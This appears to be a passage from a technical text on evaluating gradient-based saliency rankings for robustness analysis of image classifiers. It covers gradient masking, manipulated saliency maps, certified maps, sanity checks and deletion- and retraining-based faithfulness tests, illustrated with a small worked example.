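Some defences against adversarial examples work by making the gradient useless to an attacker, which is known as gradient masking. The classifier may still be easy to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can do this:

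- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds the input.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random changes to the input or network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a network that feeds its output back into itself many times.

They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on one of these effects. With attacks designed to get around the masking, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Each of those six, tested on its own, fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy. These defences are outdated, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still covers the same three categories.

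Gradient masking undermines a ranking as easily as it undermines an attack. Suppose the running example rounds every input to the nearest tenth before computing the margin. All four gradients are then zero, so the inputs tie and the ranking gives no basis for partitioning them, even though raising x2 to 0.8 still changes the decision.

The attacks that Athalye and colleagues used also help recover a ranking. For a step such as rounding, they run the real step on the forward pass and substitute a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Treating rounding as if it left the input unchanged restores the gradient (0.5, 0, 0, 0). For randomised defences, they average the gradient over many random choices. Both methods require access to the defence's code, and at best they recover the ordinary gradient, which in this example still misses x2.

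An analyst can look for signs of masking before relying on a gradient ranking. According to Athalye and colleagues, it is likely if

- attacks that take a single step succeed more often than attacks that take many,
- attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them,
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none,
- a much larger limit on the change does not make attacks more successful, or
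- attacks sometimes fail even with no limit at all.

These signs may not reveal every case of masking.

### Maps changed on purpose

Random noise disturbs a saliency map, but a deliberate change can disturb it much more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small changes to a picture that alter the map as much as possible without changing the classifier's label, taking up to 300 steps per picture. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere, which gives the search no direction, so they computed the steps with a smooth replacement and tested the results on the original network. Their attacks displaced far more of the top 1,000 pixels than random noise did. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. In one photograph, they moved the focus of the map from a lorry to a cloud above it.

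Dombrowski and colleagues went further, altering photographs to produce saliency maps of their choice. They minimised the squared difference between the current map and the target map, plus a constant times the squared change in the network's output. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. They tested six saliency methods on 100 photographs each, using the classifier VGG-16. Every photograph kept its label, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. The attack also worked on three other networks.

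The running example has only four dimensions, but its ranking is just as easy to change. Moving x1 by 0.04 and x2 by 0.11, to the input (0.54, 0.61, 0.5, 0.5), keeps the margin at exactly 0.3 but changes the gradient to (0.5, −2, 0, 0). The ranking then puts x2 first instead of x1.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each input is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient turns quickly as the input moves. For a softplus network, they prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most

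β × C × (distance travelled along the surface),

where C depends on the weights. A ReLU is the limit of softplus as β grows, so ReLU networks have no such bound and the surface can have kinks. Computing the map with a small β restores much of the original map after an attack. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, but this is considerably harder.

Ghorbani and colleagues also blame the number of input dimensions. For a single neuron with weights w, changing every dimension by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes each gradient entry by a proportion that grows with ε·(|w1| + ... + |wn|). If the weights have a fixed Euclidean length, this sum can grow with the square root of n, the number of dimensions. However, all the entries change by the same proportion, so this model explains large changes in the scores but not in their ranking. Changing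 the ranking takes at least two neurons, as in the running example.

They also stress that the gradient is correct at both inputs, before and after the change. The mistake is using a ranking from one input for a whole region around it. Scores that cover a region, such as the smear value, do not have this weakness.

Retraining a network can also change the ranking of its dimensions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it orders every pair. If two equally good models rely on two correlated inputs in opposite orders, a faithful ranking must differ between them, so it is not stable. The proof assistant Lean has checked the result.

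This problem directly affects partitions of images, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. One way to avoid it is to give up completeness and keep such pixels in the same part without ordering them. For the analysis of one fixed network, though, instability across retraining is not an error, because the retrained network may really be sensitive to different pixels.

### What completeness and linearity rule out

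Integrated gradients was meant to cure saturation, but it has a more basic limitation. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that its scores may be no better than guessing for determining how a model reacts to changes in one dimension. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- It is complete in the sense that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output at the baseline.
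- It is linear, which means that if the model is a sum of functions of single dimensions, each dimension gets the score its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

The theorem also requires that the dimension can vary continuously by some distance δ around its current value, and that the baseline has some chance of lying outside that range. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with two linear pieces outside it, as neural networks of moderate size usually are.

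Now suppose a user must decide between two possible behaviours within the range, such as "no effect" and "some effect", using only the scores. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip achieves 1, so no rule based on these scores has a better guarantee.

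The proof constructs models that differ near the input but get the same scores. We can do the same by replacing the x2 term of the running example with 4·|x2 − 0.25| − 1, which is 0 at both x2 = 0 and x2 = 0.5. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x2 a score of 0, as it would if the term were missing. Yet lowering x2 by 0.1 brings the margin to −0.1 and changes the decision. The plain gradient distinguishes the two cases, since it is 4 with the term and 0 without it.

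The guarantee concerns the worst case, so integrated gradients may still work well on a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested it on trained networks, using five tabular data sets and three image data sets. One task, close to what a partition needs, was to determine whether the output varies unusually strongly when a single dimension moves by up to 10% of its range. On almost every data set, integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but every method was close to chance on images. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, but this experiment is evidence against using them to rank individual pixels.

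Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model often enough to answer it directly. For ten pixels that may vary together, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a small effect with over 90% probability, if the model's Lipschitz constant is 1. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes from the history of saliency maps that none is guaranteed to work for every task.

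### Networks trained to have better gradients

Adversarial training, which trains a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, tends to produce clearer saliency maps. Srinivas and Fleuret cite several papers from 2017 to 2019 that found these networks' gradients follow the visible object more closely. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that adversarial training masks gradients.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks had sparser saliency maps, which also changed less when random noise was added to the input. But adversarial training could make the maps less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training restored this stability and largely preserved the sparsity.

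Srinivas and Fleuret tried gentler forms of training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One penalised large gradients. Another, called score matching, encouraged the class scores to reflect how likely each picture is within its class. Both made the gradients more useful for finding pixels that the network does not need. These gradients were even better than an ordinary network's own gradients for finding the pixels that the ordinary network does not need. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.6% with the gradient penalty and to 72.2% with score matching.

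An analyst can therefore take a ranking from a better-behaved network and use it to partition the inputs of the network under test. This is safe if the ranking only guides a search. The ranking may still miss a weakness unique to the tested network. The experiment also measured the effect of replacing unimportant pixels, not the success of attacks.

### Proving that a map is stable

An analyst can try to prove that a saliency map is stable. *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations* (Munakata, Urban and colleagues, 2022) presented the first method for verifying how a saliency map reacts to changes in brightness, a patch added to the picture, and a shift of the whole picture. The paper first defines how the map should react. For example, it should stay the same when the brightness changes and move with the picture when the picture shifts. The method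 then finds the amounts of change for which the actual map stays within a chosen distance of the expected one.

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant across any region of inputs where the same neurons stay on. If the expected map is constant there too, checking one point is enough to check the whole region. The method moves from region to region until it reaches the limit of the allowed difference. Larger networks have too many regions, so it examines only those near the outermost boundary. It describes each change by a few numbers, such as the amount of brightness, so it does not cover arbitrary changes to thousands of pixels.

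Some pictures kept their label even when they became too dark for a person to read, although their saliency maps were badly disrupted. Munakata and colleagues also observed that changes which greatly disrupt the map are more likely to cause a wrong label when combined with another change, so an unstable map can be a useful warning.

Later work certifies the ranking itself. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, determine for each pixel whether it reliably belongs to the top K% of the ranking:

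1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture and compute its saliency map.
2. Mark every pixel as being in the top K% or in the rest.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each pixel lands in each group.
4. Certify a pixel if the test shows, with 99.9% confidence, that it lands in the same group with a probability above τ. Otherwise, leave it undecided.

The certified pixels then keep their group under any change to the picture with an L2 norm below σ·Φ⁻¹(τ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, this limit is about 0.10. In effect, the method divides the pixels into two groups and leaves some undecided. The certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the map of the original picture.

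Anani and colleagues tested twelve methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. When they computed the maps at the input pixels, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. This was also true for a 152-layer network with skip connections, so skip connections do not make a trained network's gradient ranking stable enough to certify. However, an undecided pixel does not prove instability within a distance of 0.10, because the noise in the test is much larger than that. RISE, a finite-change method that does not use gradients, had the most certified pixels. It covers random parts of the picture and records how the output changes.

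A stable map can also be uninformative. At the last layer of one network, plain gradients had very high certification rates, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. The gradients were no better than chance at locating the right object in a collage of four photographs.

The running example shows how a certificate can support a misleading partition. Suppose we rank by the size of the gradient and certify the top dimension out of four, with τ = 0.75. With σ = 0.1, x1 comes first in about 84% of the noisy copies. Leaving sampling error aside, the method certifies x1 as important and the other three as unimportant for all changes smaller than 0.067 in L2 distance. The ranking is stable within that distance, but it puts x2, the only dimension that can change the decision by itself, in the bottom part. With σ = 0.2, x1 comes first in about 66% of the copies,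 and the method leaves both x1 and x2 undecided.

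## Testing whether a ranking is faithful

A ranking can be stable and still put the wrong dimensions on top. Before relying on one, an analyst should test its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what drives the classifier's output. The available tests are indirect because the dimensions a large network depends on aren't known in advance. Some tests check whether a scoring method responds to the network at all, and others check whether the top-ranked dimensions of an input affect the output more than the rest do.

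### Randomising the weights or the labels

A map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working back from the output layer towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. They compared the maps by eye, by measures of visual similarity, and by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the dimensions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

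Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, failed. Discarding these values gives clean, attractive maps, but the maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, so an analyst using them would get nearly the same partition for a trained classifier and an untrained one. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

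For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute scores stayed correlated, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. Both methods multiply by the input (or by its difference from a baseline), so the input's pattern persists.

In an image of a digit with 600 black pixels and 184 others, gradient times input gives the black pixels a score of 0 whatever the weights are. Because of these shared zeros, the rank correlation between two networks' absolute scores is about 0.98 even if they rank the other 184 pixels in unrelated orders. The correlation between their signed scores is about zero, because random signs put roughly half of the 184 pixels above the black ones and half below. Robustness rankings usually use absolute scores, so an analyst should also run the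 test on the non-zero scores alone.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed again, while Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as important. Unlike randomising the weights, this test requires a full training run.

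### What a pass or a failure is worth

A failure may be due to the task rather than the scoring method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. A correct map would then highlight the digit for both networks. They designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the relevant object, while the random network's maps highlighted both. Guided Backpropagation passed this test as easily as plain gradients did.

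The result of the weight test also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on three object detectors and scored by eye how much the maps changed. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation is equivalent to the plain gradient there. A published pass or failure is therefore weak evidence about a different network, and the test takes little enough compute to repeat.

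A very good result can also be misleading. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that a map of pure noise scores almost perfectly, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. The test therefore favours plain gradients, which are noisy in deep networks.

They also show that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, whatever their weights. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives input from two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations at least ten times as large as the other's. If the neuron's weights are randomized, the probability that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%.

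Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map but cannot rank the methods that pass. When they covered the top-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation identified influential regions much better than plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) offers two fixes. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomises the layers from the input upwards. This made the gradient methods look worse, as expected if noise had inflated their earlier results. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the map's scores rises, where entropy measures how evenly the scores spread over their range. This requires no comparison between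 maps, but it ignores which dimension has which score, information that a partition depends on.

Controls help to decide how similar a trained network's maps can be to a random network's before the test counts as failed. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies models of the Earth's weather, makes this comparison and adds two controls: it compares the maps of two random networks with different seeds, and it compares each map with the input. The integrated-gradients maps clearly passed, because the trained network's maps resembled a random network's less than two random networks' maps resembled each other.

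Even a clear pass shows only that the scores depend on the network. The running example has the margin

g(x) = 0.3 + 0.5·(x1 − 0.5) − 2·max(0, x2 − 0.6) − 3·max(0, x3 + x4 − 1.5)

and the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If we replace the coefficients 0.5, 2 and 3 with random numbers, the gradient changes, so it passes. It still ties x2 for last place, although x2 is the only dimension that can change the decision by itself.

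### Deleting and inserting dimensions

The next tests work on the network under analysis. A deletion test replaces the top-ranked dimension with some neutral value, then the next one, and so on, and records how far the output falls. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. Averaging the fall over L steps gives a single number:

deletion score = (1/(L + 1)) × the sum over k = 1, ..., L of [output for the original input − output after k replacements].

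Analysts can also delete the lowest-ranked dimensions first, and the output should fall slowly if the ranking is faithful. Alternatively, they can start from an empty input and insert the top-ranked dimensions first.

The deletion score depends heavily on the replacement value. The next table shows the score for the running example's margin under three orders of removal. Higher scores are better. The "worst value" is the end of an input's range that lowers the margin, which is 0 for x1 and 1 for the others.

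| Order of removal | Replace with 0 | Replace with 1 | Replace with worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, x4 (gradient) | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| x2, x1, x3, x4 (largest fall) | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| x3, x4, x2, x1 | 0.05 | 1.17 | 1.27 |

The gradient ranking does best when the replacement is 0, because lowering x2, x3 or x4 has no effect, but it comes last when the replacement is 1. The third order does best in the last two columns because it starts by raising x3 and x4 together. Scores computed by changing one dimension at a time would not produce this order, so a deletion test can reveal joint effects that such scores miss, but only if someone tries the right order.

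Deletion also creates inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a photograph with thousands of grey dots, and the network's confidence may collapse for that reason alone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

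This objection matters less for robustness analysis than for explanation, because an attacker may also produce unnatural inputs and the analyst wants to know how the network reacts to them. But the test should avoid changes that the attacker could not make. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1, for example, the test should not replace white pixels with black ones.

### Retraining after removal

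Hooker and colleagues' answer to unnatural inputs is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. Do this five times and average.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

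If the ranking found the informative pixels, a network retrained without them should be much less accurate. This was checked on artificial data with sixteen dimensions, only four of which carried information about the label, using the worst possible ranking, which removed those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until the twelve useless dimensions were gone.

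On all three data sets of photographs and at every level of removal, the standard methods of plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two of its variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them over the noisy copies, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

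The running example suggests one reason squaring might help. With noise of σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad ranks x1 first, because x2 has a steep slope in only 16% of the copies. Squaring gives steep slopes more weight, so x2 scores 0.63 and x1 only 0.25. VarGrad also ranks x2 first, but it gives x1 a score of 0, because the slope for x1 is the same in every copy. VarGrad would therefore put a dimension with a large, constant effect at the bottom of the ranking, which would be a serious error in a robustness analysis.

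A more basic drawback of ROAR is that it measures how much information the removed pixels carried for a new network, while the analyst wants to know about an existing one. If two pixels carry the same information and the existing network uses only one, removing that pixel may not reduce the new network's accuracy, even though an attacker could exploit it in the existing network. ROAR also tests a scoring method on a whole data set, not a single ranking, and it takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered data sets to compare 18 methods.

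### Filling the gaps more carefully

The shape or position of the removed region can reveal the label. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to predict the label from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR scores the map poorly.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that this happens with real pictures. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the outlines of the removed regions, with no pixel values. For one scoring method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

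Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

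Rong and colleagues used this to compare eight scoring methods. With a fixed fill value, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of the methods, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also changed the rankings much less. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84, so ROAD skips retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR.

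*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD works only for images, since the columns of a table have no neighbours to average. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. This is probably because using a blurry map removes whole patches, which the surrounding pixels cannot restore, while using a speckled one leaves plenty of intact neighbours. This bias may explain part of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

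### The smallest adversarial change inside and outside

A more direct test for robustness work measures how much an attacker must perturb one part of the input to change the classifier's prediction. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) uses this distance, the part's radius, under the name Robustness-S. If the top-ranked part contains the important dimensions, its radius should be small and the radius of the remaining dimensions should be large. A part-by-part robustness analysis reports these same radii.

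In the running example, the finite-change ranking passes the test because the L-infinity radius is 0.2 inside its top part, {1, 2}, and 0.3 outside it. The gradient ranking fails because only changes outside its top part, {1}, can alter the decision.

*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) describes a score that does not depend on one cut point. The score is the area under a curve of the smallest adversarial change to the top dimension, the top two, the top three and so on, and lower is better. The finite-change ranking gives values of 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The gradient ranking gives the same values except for the first, which does not exist. The gradient ranking's area is therefore finite only under a convention, such as counting a missing value as the full range of movement, here 0.5.

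Comparing parts of unequal size is unfair. Suppose a linear margin has 784 dimensions, of which the top 78 each have a slope of 5 and the other 706 each have a slope of 1. An attacker who may change every dimension in a part by the same amount can lower the margin at a rate of 5 × 78 = 390 inside the top part and 706 outside it. The smallest adversarial change is therefore smaller outside the top part, even though the ranking is perfect. A fairer test compares the top part with random sets of the same size. A random set of 78 dimensions has a combined slope of about 109, so an attacker needs a change about 3.6 times as large in the random set as in the top part.

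Finding the smallest change exactly is as hard as the robustness problem that the ranking is meant to simplify. Most analysts will have to use an attack, which gives only an upper bound, and an attack guided by gradients may well do better on dimensions with large gradients. To be certain that the top part is weaker, the analyst needs an adversarial example that changes only that part, and a verifier's proof that no change of the same size to the remaining inputs produces one. *Don't Lie to Me!* uses a verifier and binary search to narrow down these distances.

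*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects that inputs altered in this way may fall outside the model's training distribution. As with deletion, this objection is stronger against an explanation meant for people than against a measurement of what an attacker can do.

### Random rankings and exact scores on a sample

A ranking's score needs a baseline to be meaningful. Random rankings are the obvious choice and are easy to generate. A ranking no better than random would beat all of 100 random ones about 1% of the time. The VeriX experiments compared the method's traversal order with random orders, whereas the DeepGame experiments included no random partition. An edge detector is a stricter baseline because it uses the image but not the network. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, plain gradients did not beat it.

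Another check is to make a finite change to some of the dimensions, one at a time, and compare the exact effects on the output with the ranking. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) replaced 100 randomly chosen pixels one at a time in each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and correlated each pixel's saliency with the resulting change in the output. The average correlation was close to zero for all four saliency methods.

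A robustness analyst would use the largest fall in the margin instead. Testing four values in each of 100 dimensions takes 400 forward passes. In the running example, where scoring every dimension is easy, the rank correlation between the gradient ranking and the finite-change ranking is only 0.27.

With 100 dimensions, chance produces rank correlations of about ±0.1, so a value of 0.15 could easily be chance. A random sample can also miss the most important dimensions. If only five of a digit's 784 pixels can change the label, a sample of 100 contains none of them about half the time. It is safer to score every dimension in the top part and a sample from each of the other parts. A large fall for a dimension in the bottom part shows that it was ranked too low.

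Even exact scores for single dimensions would rank x3 and x4 last, so the sample should include some pairs. For each pair, the analyst compares the fall from changing both dimensions together with the sum of the falls from changing each alone. For x3 and x4, the joint fall is 1.5 and the sum is 0. Testing every pair of pixels in a digit takes millions of runs, so neighbouring pixels are a sensible place to start.

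### How well the tests agree

Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether such tests give consistent results, with methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They compared plain gradients, gradient times input, SHAP, an edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels.

The results depended on the order of deletion and the replacement colour. With the average colour, gradient times input ranked highest when the most important pixels were deleted first and lowest when the least important were deleted first. The edge detector did very well when the least important pixels were deleted first, because it gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those removes little information. With random colours, SHAP ranked highest instead of gradient times input.

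Results also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured agreement between pictures with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every picture and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Values below about 0.65 usually count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. A precise average over 10,000 pictures can therefore be a poor guide to the next picture. This is a problem for robustness analysis, which usually deals with one input at a time. They tested only one network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general law.

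Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found the same dependence on the replacement in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, which tested seven saliency methods on a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. The classifier is a transformer, a network that divides each image into patches and combines information from them using a mechanism called attention. They removed patches in four ways. Three filled the patch with a fixed brightness, and the fourth, attention masking, made the network ignore the patch.

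The table shows the area under the confidence curve for a random ranking and three of the methods. Lower is better, because confidence should fall quickly.

| Ranking | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
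| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method barely beat the random ranking, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so confidence probably fell sharply whichever patches were blacked out first. With attention masking, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. An analyst who had tried only black patches might have concluded that all these rankings were useless.

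Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, so the maps were no longer specific to one class. The score with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from explaining a specific class. This is another reason to compute sensitivity scores from the margin, which compares the predicted class with the other classes. The classifier was right in only 57% of cases, and the test set had 116 scans, so the order of the methods may differ for other networks.

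### A ranking that held up

Saliency has also identified a small set of inputs that proved to be enough for classification. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025) trained small networks to predict whether a Kronecker coefficient is zero. Kronecker coefficients are whole numbers that describe how certain symmetries combine, and no simple rule is known for telling which of them are zero. Each coefficient is specified by three lists of whole numbers. Each list runs from largest to smallest, adds up to n, and is padded with zeros to length n, so the classifier has 3n input dimensions. (Mathematicians call these lists partitions, in a different sense from the partitions of input dimensions above.)

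Gradients showed that the middle entries of each list mattered least. Butbaia and colleagues then trained a classifier on only the first three and last three entries of each list. For n = 14, this reduced the input from 42 dimensions to 18. Accuracy hardly changed, staying in the mid-80% range.

This confirms that the selected entries are sufficient, but not that they are the only good choice. A different type of network relied mostly on the first half of each list and did about as well. The entries constrain one another because they are sorted and have a fixed sum, so several subsets carry much the same information. Hooker and colleagues found a similar weakness when they kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. Accuracy after retraining was nearly the same for every ranking, so the test barely distinguished good rankings from bad ones.

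### Which test to use

Randomising the classifier's weights is a sensible first test for any gradient method, since it takes only minutes. After that, the best test is usually a small trial of the task the ranking is for.

| Use of the ranking | Test | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping dimensions into parts | Smallest adversarial change in the top part, compared with random parts of the same size | The parts do not separate sensitive dimensions from insensitive ones |
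| Analysing only the top dimensions | Finite-change scores for a sample of the omitted dimensions and pairs | The analysis leaves out changes that an attacker could use |
| Guiding a search for adversarial examples | Time and distance to the first one found, compared with random rankings | The ranking slows the search down |
| Choosing which range to split | Number of boxes on a few small problems, compared with splitting the widest range | The verifier does unnecessary work |
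| Ordering dimensions for an explanation | Size of the explanation, compared with random orders | The explanations are larger than necessary |

When tests conflict, the analyst should first check whether they used the same replacement values, size of change, and output (such as the margin or a probability), because differences in these cause many conflicts. The analyst should then give the most weight to the test whose changes are closest to those the robustness analysis permits.

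Deleting from the top of the ranking tests whether the top dimensions are decisive, while deleting from the bottom tests whether the bottom ones have little effect, so the two tests can disagree. An analyst who plans to ignore the bottom dimensions needs the ranking to pass the second test, however well it does on the first. If a method fails the weight test but does well when tested directly on the network, as Guided Backpropagation did for Binder and colleagues, its ranking may still be useful for that network. The method would be a poor choice for comparing two networks, because it might give both the same ranking.

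If two rankings still look equally good, the analyst should run the analysis with both. If the part radii differ, the analyst should report both sets of radii and the partition used for each.
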